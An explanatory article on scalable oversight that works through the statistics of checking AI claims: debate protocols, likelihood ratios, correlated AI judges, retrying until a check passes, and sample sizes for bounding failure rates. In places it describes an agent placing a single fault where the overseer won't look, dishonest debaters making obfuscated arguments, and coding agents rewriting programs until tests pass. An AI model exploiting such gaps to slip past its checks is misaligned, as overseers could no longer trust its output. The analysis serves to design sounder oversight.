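# How much evidence an overseer needs before trusting an AI's claim

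## What it means to check an AI's claim, and what checking costs

When an AI system produces a program, a contract or a research report, it also claims, explicitly or implicitly, that the program works, that the contract protects the client, or that the evidence supports the conclusion. Researchers call the AI that makes the claim the prover. The overseer is the person, or the weaker AI acting in a person's place, who decides whether to accept it. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot fully check unaided, or that would take them too much time or money to check. Much of its theory comes from statistics, which relates the number of observations to the confidence they justify, and from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory and communication a problem requires.

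*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team, initially three engineers, that had the company's coding agent, Codex, write every line of an internal product. Over five months, the code grew to about a million lines through roughly 1,500 pull requests (changes that a programmer or an agent submits for review). People could review these changes but did not have to, and over time the team handed almost all of the reviewing to other agents.

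The engineers could not have reviewed all the code carefully in the time they had. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of 371 and 246 programs and found that individual reviews were effective at a pace of 200 lines an hour or less. At 200 lines an hour, a million lines take 5,000 hours. Three people working forty-hour weeks have about 2,600 hours between them in five months, enough to review about half the code if they did nothing else. They would probably also have missed many defects in the half they read, since reviewers in the study who kept to the recommended pace caught only somewhat more than half of code defects. Those reviewers were developers checking their own programs, so the figures apply only roughly to AI-written code.

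In practice, people often skim the AI work they review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In the survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

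### Three kinds of claim

How much checking is enough depends on what the AI claims.

An AI may claim that a single answer is correct, for instance that a particular pull request fixes a bug and opens no security hole. Formal mathematics offers the clearest example. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents a 13-million-line proof that Anthropic's model Claude wrote in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Nobody has to read the whole proof to accept the theorem. As Asher explains in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026), automatic checks confirm that the code proves the theorem from Lean's standard axioms, and the theorem's statement takes up only a few lines. The overseer does have to read those lines, because the checks establish only that statement. Asher also compared parts of the proof with the papers it draws on and found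 that some intermediate results are narrower than the published ones, which matters to anyone who wanted the published argument itself confirmed. Proofs that take little work to check suit claims about a single answer, as do interactive proofs, in which the overseer questions one prover, and debates, in which two provers argue against each other.

Another kind of claim is about the failure rate, p, which is the share of an AI's outputs, on a stated distribution of tasks, that are wrong or harmful. An example is "Fewer than one in a thousand of this agent's changes introduces a vulnerability." No single change can establish such a claim, so the overseer needs many outputs that someone has already judged right or wrong. The suitable methods are statistical: random sampling, sequential tests that stop once there is enough evidence, and random audits. The distribution is part of the claim, because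 a rate measured on routine bug fixes is weak evidence of the rate for changes to payment code. A low rate also doesn't show that the change now awaiting approval is correct and harmless. Few organisations seem to collect the data needed to estimate failure rates. In the survey that Kerner reports, 22% of respondents said their organisations track the defects that reach production.

An AI may also claim that an argument supports its conclusion, as when it submits a research report or a case for deploying a new system. The argument may be worthless even if the conclusion is true, or it may prove less than the AI claims even if each step is sound. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect the second problem if AI agents take over research on AI safety, because even correct results could be combined wrongly and produce too much confidence. Complexity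 theorists model claims about arguments as problems whose answer is "yes" exactly when there is a proof that someone could verify in a limited number of steps, consulting human judgement along the way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with these problems. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, call them arguably the most important for safety, because they include the case where a model proposes a plan and argues at length that it will work. Debate is the main method for such problems, but it has a known weakness called the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument whose flaw is so hard to find that the honest opponent cannot point it out to the overseer.

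### What a check can guarantee

A checking procedure can be judged by its completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the overseer accepts a true claim with high probability if the prover argues honestly. Soundness means that the overseer rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does. Some papers, such as *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), require soundness only against cheating provers with bounded computing power. Neither property is enough alone, because an overseer could get perfect completeness by accepting every claim, or perfect soundness by rejecting every claim.

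Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a debate as having completeness c if the overseer accepts a true claim with probability at least c, and soundness s if the overseer accepts a false one with probability at most s, with c above one half and s below it. The gap between c and s can be modest, because the overseer can repeat the procedure and go with the majority. If c is 2/3 and s is 1/3, a standard bound puts the chance of a wrong majority after n independent runs at no more than e^(−n/18), so 83 runs bring it under 1% but use 83 times as much of every resource.

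The risk limit, δ, is the largest chance the overseer will tolerate of accepting a false claim, and a procedure is good enough for a claim when s is no greater than δ. A risk limit of 1% does not mean that 99% of accepted claims are true, because if every claim that arrives is false, every accepted claim is false too, however rare acceptance is. To get from the risk limit to the share of accepted claims that are true, the overseer needs likelihood ratios, which measure how far a check should shift belief.

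All these definitions assume that something settles what is true. In a mathematical problem, the rules settle it. For a contract or a research plan, the only standard may be what competent people would conclude. Theorists represent that standard with an oracle, a source that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgement as a function that takes a question and returns 0 or 1. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) also let the oracle stand for an outside database such as the web.

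If the oracle's answers define the truth, a perfectly sound procedure guarantees only agreement with human judgement, even where that judgement is mistaken. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), by contrast, the human does the checking and may do it badly, so the guarantees depend on two error rates for each round of questioning: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. Whoever applies the method has to supply both rates.

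### Costs that must be kept apart

Formulas for the work needed to check a claim usually use big-O notation. The work is O(f(n)) if, for all large enough inputs, it stays below some fixed multiple of f(n), where n is the size of the input. Roughly speaking, doubling the input size at most doubles O(n) work and adds at most a fixed amount to O(log n) work. O(1) work stays below a fixed limit, whatever the input.

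The notation omits the constant factor, which may be enormous in practice. A worse source of confusion is that papers in this field use "cost" for at least five different quantities, so it can be unclear which one a formula counts.

| Cost | One unit | Example from code review |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | One question that a person answers | "Does this function do what the customer asked for?" |
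| Positions read | One bit, line or passage that the overseer looks at | One line of a pull request |
| Overseer's computing time | One step of the overseer's own program | Part of an automated test run |
| Provers' computing time | One step of an AI's work | Writing the code, or arguing for it |
| Labelled test cases | One output that someone has already judged right or wrong | An old pull request that an expert has audited in full |

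The word "query" can mean either a question to the oracle or a look at one position in a text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) prove that a constant number of queries is enough for a debate, where a query is a human judgement, so a rater would see a few sentences of a contract whatever its length. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits that the judge inspects in the input and the debaters' messages. Their measure doesn't limit the length of those messages or the amount of work the debaters do.

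Checking a claim can take very little of one resource and a lot of another. One protocol from Chen and colleagues needs only one question to the oracle, yet the overseer's computing time still grows in proportion to the input size. Theorists therefore look for "doubly efficient" methods, which limit the work of both the provers and the overseer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version in which the provers' time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, and the number of questions the overseer asks grows more slowly than the input.

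People do only some of this work. In the training scheme of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters also use human judgement, but they predict what a person would answer, and real raters answer only the overseer's questions. The amount of human labour therefore depends only on the overseer's queries. The number of queries doesn't show how many hours that labour takes, though. One question may take a rater ten seconds and the next a week, and the formulas count both the same, apart from the time it takes to read a longer question.

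### Random error and chosen error

Suppose an agent delivers 1,000 files, and each independently has a 5% chance of being faulty. An overseer who wants a 95% chance of finding at least one fault has to read 59 files, because the chance that all 59 are sound is 0.95 to the power 59, which is just under 0.05. The overseer can read any 59 files, including the first 59 in the folder.

An agent that chooses where to err may need only one bad file among 1,000 to achieve its purpose. If it can predict which files the overseer will open, it can put the error in another file and the overseer will find nothing. If the overseer picks files at random, checking 59 gives a 5.9% chance of opening the bad one, and a 95% chance requires checking 950.

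The first calculation uses ordinary statistics to average over errors assumed to be random, and it holds as long as that assumption does. The second has to cover every strategy the prover could use, so the only randomness it can rely on is the overseer's own. Soundness is a guarantee of this second, stronger kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues demand it even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing time. Some of Chen and colleagues' protocols meet that standard, while others need fewer rounds of exchange but are secure only against cheats with realistic computing power. Conversation adds a difficulty because a prover's answers can steer the overseer's next question, so *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* requires its bound on wrongly passed claims to hold after every possible course of the dialogue.

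The spot check fails more because a single fault can be decisive than because the agent has bad intent. Had the agent needed fifty bad files to do harm, a random sample of 59 would have caught it about as reliably as it catches random error. Chen and colleagues capture this distinction by calling a computation robust if changing a small share of the oracle's answers does not change the result. A majority vote among many reviewers is often robust, while a contract in which one misplaced comma can cost millions is not.

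Many real errors are neither random nor deliberate. Bowkis and colleagues assume no scheming, but still expect AI-run safety research to contain systematic errors that nobody detects, because it involves many tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. These errors cluster where the overseer is likely to miss them, so a calculation that treats them as random will be too optimistic.

### Too expensive, or impossible to understand

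AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes scalable oversight as the problem of correctly rewarding behaviour that is "beyond humans' ability to efficiently judge". Because it includes the word "efficiently", this description can cover two rather different problems.

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research distinguishes two problems for overseers. He thinks the more central one is that an AI takes a great many actions, and people could understand any one of them if they investigated for long enough but don't have time to investigate them all. He accepts that it also matters when a very powerful AI's actions have subtle properties that people are unable to understand, which is the case that discussions of scalable oversight tend to focus on. To understand a bug fix in Shlegeris's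 sense, a reviewer needs to know how good it is and whether it does harm, but not what the best possible fix would be. The aim of scalable oversight is then to get more quality for the same amount of human time.

The argument depends on the budget per action, because a project that must oversee many actions will never spend anything near its whole budget on one of them. At OpenAI, three engineers who did nothing but review would have had about 1.7 hours for each of the 1,500 pull requests. The average pull request had some 670 lines, which would take 3.3 hours to review at the pace that Kemerer and Paulk support. Shlegeris adds that much of the risk comes from early transformative models that are not far ahead of people. It seems implausible to him that a dangerous action by such a model would escape a review that used the project's entire budget, but very plausible that it would escape the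 review it would actually get.

If larger models learn more from each example, developers might do best to buy far fewer judgements and spend far more on each. Shlegeris also distinguishes between a process that produces too few judgements for the money and one that produces them too late. Delay was the concern in the OpenAI project, where Lopopolo defends light checks before merging because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This argument is reasonable for mistakes that someone can undo.

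The rival view is that for some outputs no budget is large enough. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this can happen even without superhuman subtlety, because where human judgement is systematically flawed, a longer look may only repeat the error. The disagreement is about how far more spending on checking can reduce the chance that the overseer accepts a bad output. On Shlegeris's account, that chance does fall to an acceptable level, but only at a cost beyond a normal budget. On the rival account, it levels off above the risk limit.

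Adding code reviewers could catch many more defects or none. If each careful reader independently misses half the defects, a quarter remain after two readers and an eighth after three. If all three miss the same defects, the second and third are paid to find nothing new. The value of extra reviewers therefore probably varies by task, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

Most of the theory assumes the quantitative view. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state as a key limitation that the debaters must be able to write out reasoning that careful human analysis, however extensive, could have judged correct. In a reply to Shlegeris, one of the paper's co-authors endorsed the quantitative view and said that the paper is its purest case for debate, although obfuscated arguments bring back some of the other problem. Shlegeris suggests measuring how the quality of human oversight changes with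 the resources devoted to it, for example when people audit code for hidden backdoors. Such an experiment could show when additional resources stop improving oversight much, at least for flaws that the experimenters planted themselves and can therefore count.

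## How much one check tells the overseer

A passed check makes a claim more likely to be true, and how much more likely depends on how often false claims also pass. Suppose an AI submits 1,000 bug fixes, of which half work, and the overseer's check passes 95% of the working fixes and 10% of the broken ones. Then 475 working fixes and 50 broken ones pass. The odds that a fix worked were even before the check. For a fix that passed, they are 9.5 to 1, a probability of about 90%.

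Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the counting. The probability that a claim is true, given a pass, is P(pass | true) × P(true) / P(pass). The probability that it is false is P(pass | false) × P(false) / P(pass). Dividing one by the other removes P(pass) and leaves the rule in its odds form:

odds after the pass = odds before the pass × P(pass | true) / P(pass | false)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, here 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. Turing called it the "factor" in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a codebreaking paper from the Second World War that stayed secret for decades. He worked with the factor's logarithm so that he could add separate pieces of evidence instead of multiplying them. His unit was the deciban, and one deciban of evidence multiplies the odds by about 1.26. One bit doubles the odds, so it equals about three decibans. In the example,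 a pass gives log₂ 9.5, or about 3.2 bits, in favor of the claim. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.90, or one eighteenth, which is about 4.2 bits against it.

An overseer who wants to be 99.9% sure needs odds of 999 to 1, which takes about 10 bits of evidence starting from even odds. Three independent passes supply 9.7 bits and raise the probability to only 99.88%, so the overseer needs a fourth. If only one in a hundred of the AI's fixes works, the claim starts 6.6 bits below even odds, and the overseer needs 16.6 bits in total, which takes six passes. After the first pass, the odds that the fix works are only 9.5 to 99, so it is still probably broken.

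The false-pass rate matters far more than the pass rate for true claims. Raising the pass rate for working fixes from 95% to 100% would add less than a tenth of a bit of evidence per pass, while cutting the false-pass rate from 10% to 1% would add 3.3 bits. But the 5% failure rate for working fixes adds up over repeated checks. If the overseer requires a fix to pass every check, only 81% of working fixes will pass all four of four checks, and only 74% will pass all six of six.

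### How the number of checks grows

The overseer doesn't know in advance whether a check will pass, so it helps to know how much evidence a check yields on average. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. For each possible result, take the evidence it gives in bits, weight it by the probability of that result if the claim is true, and add:

D = 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.10) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.90) ≈ 2.9 bits

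If the claim is false, the same check gives an average of 3.4 bits of evidence against it. The two numbers differ because the divergence isn't symmetric. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) describes the divergence as the long-run rate at which the logarithm of the evidence grows per observation.

The Chernoff–Stein lemma converts this average into a number of checks. Suppose the overseer makes n independent checks of the same kind and must accept true claims with some fixed probability, say 95%. Under the best possible rule that meets this requirement, the probability of accepting a false claim shrinks roughly as 2^(−nD). The overseer therefore needs about log₂(1/δ)/D checks for a risk limit of δ. In the example, that is 3.5 checks for a risk limit of one in a thousand and 6.9 for one in a million. The actual numbers are somewhat higher, because the formula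 is exact only in the limit of many checks.

The best rule allows some checks to fail. An overseer who runs ten checks and accepts any fix that passes at least eight will accept 98.8% of working fixes and about one broken fix in 2.7 million, so extra checks can reduce both kinds of error at once. Stopping as soon as there is enough evidence, as in Abraham Wald's sequential test, lowers the average number of checks further, but the average still grows with log(1/δ).

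Logarithmic growth is very good news for an overseer, if the checks really are independent.

### Checks that share a blind spot

Turing stated the condition that the pieces of evidence must be independent both among the cases where the theory is true and among the cases where it is false. He also saw that a calculation could go wrong even when its arithmetic was right. In one example, three intercepted messages have the same letters in the 17th and 18th places. He guessed a prior chance of one in five million that a rule fixed those letters, multiplied it by the factor for three coincidences, and got odds of about 60 to 1 for the rule. He then called the argument partly fallacious because it compared a permanent rule only with chance, and warned of "the possibility of there being other theories not yet suggested".

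For an overseer with several checks, the neglected theory is usually that the claim is false in a way that all of them miss. A small model shows the effect. Let 2% of false claims lie in a blind spot, where every check passes them, and let each check pass the remaining false claims independently 8.2% of the time. One check still has an overall false-pass rate of 10%, so a test of any single check would reveal nothing unusual. The chance that a false claim passes n checks is

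0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082^n

which never falls below 2%. The table shows how sure the overseer should be after n passes out of n, starting from even odds, if true claims pass each check independently 95% of the time.

| Passes out of passes | Independent checks | Checks with a 2% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 99.88% | 97.7% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 97.6% |
| 10 | above 99.9999% | 96.8% |

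With the blind spot, confidence can't reach the 99.9% target. It peaks at three passes and then declines. A true claim should fail one check in twenty, so a long unbroken run of passes begins to suggest the claim is in the blind spot. After 77 straight passes, the evidence would point against the claim.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analysed the same effect in police line-ups. It used estimates from earlier experiments that a witness picks out a guilty suspect about 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. It also assumed that 1% of line-ups are so biased that nine witnesses in ten pick the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can then establish guilt with 95% certainty. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence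 than three. The paper cites a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if all the judges voted to condemn him.

AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' work, share enough errors that a panel of them counts as a smaller number of independent judges. This effective number is commonly calculated as n / (1 + (n − 1)k), where n is the size of the panel and k is the average correlation between two judges' errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested a panel of ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each, on choosing the better of two responses. The average correlation was 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. If the correlation stayed at that level, even an unlimited panel would be worth fewer than five. The formula describes how much the panel's average error rate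 varies, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim caution that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

More accurate judges were not more independent. In the same study, three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models than with each other, so a mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But the panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%), so adding more independent judges helps only if they are accurate enough.

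*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a blind spot shared by a panel of nine judges. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one item, on average. On any of those 51 items where all nine gave the same wrong answer, even an overseer who accepted only unanimous verdicts would have accepted it.

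Switching to a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with models built for grading and finds that their errors are correlated. The language models repeated nearly all of the main specialised model's confident errors. The data can't separate the possible causes, which include shared training, overly literal reading and unwritten grading conventions. Part of the apparent error may also come from disagreement among the human raters whose scores served as the standard.

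An overseer also can't reliably find the blind spot by looking for disagreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that when models consistently share an error, they don't contradict each other, and estimates based on agreement fail. Measuring the floor requires answers from outside the panel. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples. But confirming that a blind spot covers fewer than one false claim in a thousand takes thousands of claims already known to be false, and these must resemble the ones the overseer will face.

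Asking more judges can reduce the evidence. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used published verdicts from eight AI judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A judge picked at random passed 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, so a pass gave only 0.9 bits of evidence. Taking the majority of nine such calls raised these rates to 95.5% and 53.4%, so a pass gave slightly less evidence than one from a single call. A third of the wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote amplifies whichever verdict most judges give. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, wrong answers mostly failed to win majorities, and nine calls multiplied the likelihood ratio by about 1.4. Iyengar proves that, when there are many candidate answers, extra votes hurt exactly when they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor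 than that of right ones.

### Searching for an answer that passes

All these figures assume that the AI submits an answer without first trying it against the check. If it tries 100 wrong answers and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, about ten will pass, and the chance that none does is 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. The check's false-pass rate is still 10% for any one answer, but a pass is now almost no evidence that the submitted answer is right, because an AI with no right answer could almost always find a wrong one that passes.

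An AI can do this without intending to deceive. A coding agent that keeps rewriting a program until the tests pass is running the same search. Trying N wrong answers multiplies the chance of a false pass by at most N, so the search cancels at most log₂ N bits of evidence. For 100 answers that is 6.6 bits, which the overseer could recover with two more independent checks of the same strength. If the checks share a blind spot, adding more of them can't recover the loss. For example, if 2% of wrong answers pass every check of this kind, a search through 100 wrong answers has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. An AI that can submit only once, and can't run the check or predict its result beforehand, gains nothing from searching.

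In ordinary use, some of the candidates are right. Let r be the share of attempts that are right, t the share of right attempts that pass and f the false-pass rate. An attempt passes with probability A = tr + f(1 − r). Iyengar shows that if a system makes N independent attempts at a task and submits one of those that passed, chosen at random, the chance that it submits a right answer is

(tr/A) × (1 − (1 − A)^N)

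With the check from the bug-fix example and a model that is right one time in five, the success rate rises from 19% with one attempt to 67% with ten. It cannot exceed tr/A, which is 70%. Bayes' rule gives the same limit: prior odds of 1 to 4, multiplied by 9.5, become 9.5 to 4. More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but they don't make a pass stronger evidence.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that false passes limit what repeated attempts can achieve, however much computing is used. They let models retry programming problems until a solution passed the standard tests, then tested the passing solutions much more thoroughly. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited retries. When the researchers also applied a penalty for each wrong program that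 passed the standard tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computing. When the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the reward for a right one, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

Later work has separated finding a right answer from recognising it. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) analyses how a sampling method's shortfall depends on the generator's coverage, meaning its ability to produce right answers at all, and on how often the verifier passes right and wrong answers. In Iyengar's data, a small Llama model given thousands of attempts produced at least one right answer to 98% of a set of mathematics problems, but majority voting among its answers stayed near 43% accuracy. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that only a few domains, such as formal proof, have a verifier that can turn coverage into correct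 answers, and that test suites and learned graders score a proxy that wrong answers can still satisfy.

How much a check tells the overseer also depends on which model is being checked. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A pass could therefore give the overseer up to 6 bits of evidence that the weak model's program is correct, but at most 1.7 bits for the stronger model's. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong. This is consistent with Iyengar's result because a weak model submits so many wrong programs that many can pass even when the false-pass rate is low. At Iyengar's rates, if the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, wrong programs would make up 12% of the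 weak model's passes and 3% of the strong one's.

For oversight, the rise in the false-pass rate is the more worrying of the two findings. An overseer who measures a check on today's model and applies the figure to a more capable successor will probably overrate the check. Re-measuring helps. If the check scores answers, as a reward model does, the overseer can also adjust the passing threshold, which isn't possible with a test that only passes or fails them. When Iyengar compared two Llama models using a fixed threshold, more of the stronger model's wrong answers passed on 16 of 19 reward models. The pattern disappeared once Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed.

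An agent's own judge may have a similar weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that a judge model marks a wrong answer correct when it would have made the same mistake, so it tends to overrate weaker models, especially those from its own provider.

### When the person checking makes mistakes

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* models deliberation without using average false-pass rates. A person reviews one fixed claim by questioning the AI that made it. In each round, the person picks something to check, the AI supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. If a check fails, the person rejects the claim and the review ends. Each pass raises a running evidence value, which starts at 1, and the person accepts the claim when the value reaches 1/δ. If they run out of rounds first, they also reject the claim.

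The amount a pass adds depends on two numbers. Let q be the largest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person does it properly, and let h be the smallest chance that the person does it properly. In the worst case a botched check always passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

1 − h(1 − q)

and each pass divides the evidence value by this number. If q is 10% and h is 95%, the number is 0.145 and a pass multiplies the evidence by 6.9. Human error sets a limit of its own: even a check that no false claim could pass would multiply the evidence by at most 20 in the hands of someone who errs 5% of the time.

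The soundness theorem limits the probability that the person accepts a false claim to at most δ, whatever strategy the AI uses. A false claim passes a round with probability at most 0.145, and its evidence drops to zero if it fails, so its expected evidence after the round is no higher than before. A quantity that is never negative, starts at 1 and doesn't rise on average reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The person in the example needs four passes for a risk limit of one in a thousand.

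The completeness theorem gives a lower bound on the chance that a true claim is accepted. In each round, the AI must answer adequately and the person must check the answer properly. The bound is the product of these probabilities over all the rounds needed. If the AI always answers adequately and the person checks properly 95% of the time, a true claim that needs four rounds has at least an 81% chance of acceptance. If the AI also answers adequately only 95% of the time, the bound falls to 66%.

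These theorems require a lot of the verifier. The bound q must hold for every false claim under review, against every prover and after every possible course of the conversation. If a judge passes 10% of false claims on average because it always passes the same tenth of them, the only valid bound for those claims is 1, and repeated passes add no evidence. The bound h must hold even when the AI gives accurate answers in a form designed to confuse, and a success rate averaged over many reviewers doesn't establish that. The person must never fail a true claim after an adequate answer and a properly executed check, must fix the threshold beforehand, and must have enough rounds to reach it. The theorems don't require the rounds to be independent, and soundness doesn't require the AI to be honest.

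The safest way to get a valid q is for the verifier to choose what to check at random. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule satisfies 100 requirements, and an organiser checks one at random each round. If only one requirement fails, a properly done check misses it 99% of the time. With a risk limit of 5% and an organiser who checks properly 90% of the time, the schedule must pass 332 checks before it is accepted. If the organiser draws at random in only a fifth of the rounds and follows hunches in the rest, it must pass 1,663. The guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule is then almost zero, because one mistake by the organiser can end the review. Checking all 100 requirements once would be far better.

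Splitting a review into small checks helps when each check exposes a large share of errors and is much easier to do properly than the whole review. In the paper's example, five randomised tests of a matrix product meet a 5% risk limit, but redoing the multiplication does not, because a person doing it errs about 6% of the time. This result depends on assumed figures for mental effort, and halving the figure for the full multiplication brings it within the limit too.

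The paper's simulations replaced the person with a second AI that followed no threshold rule and ran no prescribed checks. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Haiku 4.5 as verifier, the verifier accepted 67% of true initial answers and 15% of false ones without revision, so acceptance provided 2.2 bits of evidence that an answer was true. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, the same pair accepted 25% of true answers and 32% of false ones, so acceptance was slight evidence against an answer, although the difference could be chance. With GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, acceptance still provided about one bit on that exam. Nobody has measured how reliably people carry out such checks, so h remains an assumption for human reviewers.

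## How many outputs to sample to bound a failure rate

Suppose an overseer wants to know how often an AI fails at some kind of task, and judges n outputs picked at random. If a share p of all outputs are failures, each pick misses them with probability 1 − p, and all n picks miss them with probability

(1 − p)^n

If the failure rate is 1%, the chance that 299 random checks find no failures is just under 5%. An overseer who finds none in 299 checks can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. As with any risk limit, the 95% is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what the overseer believed beforehand.

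For a small claimed failure rate p, the number of clean checks needed is close to ln(1/δ)/p, where δ is the risk limit. Since ln 20 is about 3, 95% confidence takes about 3/p checks, which statisticians call the rule of three. A claim of "below one in a thousand" takes about 3,000 clean checks, and "below one in a million" takes about 3 million. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number of checks by only 2.3, while lowering the claimed rate tenfold multiplies it by ten.

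The rule also gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions an evaluation of an OpenAI model that found no instance of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 930.

These figures assume that the overseer recognises every failure. If the overseer catches only a share c of failures, clean results bound c × p instead of p, so the overseer needs about 3/(cp) checks to bound the failure rate at p.

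They also assume that the AI produces far more outputs than the overseer samples. In a batch of N outputs with D failures, each clean pick leaves fewer good outputs to draw from, so the chance of missing every failure is

(N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with n factors in all.

If 15 of the OpenAI team's 1,500 pull requests had been bad, a random sample of 271 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewing those 271 at 3.3 hours each would have taken about 900 hours, roughly a third of the three engineers' time. Because careful reviewers catch only somewhat more than half of code defects, finding nothing wrong in all 271 would have supported an upper bound on the failure rate closer to 2% than to 1%. For larger batches with the same 1% failure rate, the required sample rises towards 299 and levels off, so a billion outputs need a sample about the same size as a hundred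 thousand do.

### Rejecting good systems

A test that allows no failures will often reject a system that is good enough. A system that fails once in 200 outputs has a failure rate of half the 1% limit, yet it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 checks without a failure. Acceptance sampling, a method from industrial quality control, deals with this by setting in advance how many items to check and how many failures to allow. The inspector chooses these numbers to control both the chance of accepting a bad batch and the chance of rejecting a good one.

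Each plan below has about a 5% chance of accepting a system that fails 1% of the time. The plans differ in how likely they are to accept systems that fail less often.

| Outputs checked | Failures allowed | Chance of accepting a 0.5% failure rate | Chance of accepting a 0.1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 97% |
| about 3,100 | 22 | 95% | almost 100% |

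Twice as many checks are enough to distinguish a system with a 1% failure rate from one with a 0.1% rate, but the overseer needs ten times as many to distinguish it reliably from one with a 0.5% rate.

The overseer also has to choose the plan before looking at the results. An overseer who starts with the first plan but switches to the second if one failure turns up will accept a system with a 1% failure rate 7.6% of the time, more often than either plan allows. Tests designed to stop early correct for checking the results repeatedly.

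### Very low failure rates

Decades ago, the rule of three was already a problem for engineers of safety-critical software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a computer runs for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Testers running 10,000 of these computers at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

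Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines test data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times. Common faults show up first, so each further fix takes longer to reach and removes a rarer fault. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule that out except another long run without failures. The same doubt seems to apply when a developer retrains an AI model after each failure, because retraining can change how the model behaves on other tasks.

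Butler and Finelli did find an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test shrinks to 16 days. AI systems partly fit this exception, since a developer can run many copies of a model at once. But someone also has to decide whether each answer is right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than running the program. Reviewing 3 million pull requests at 3.3 hours each would take about 10 million hours.

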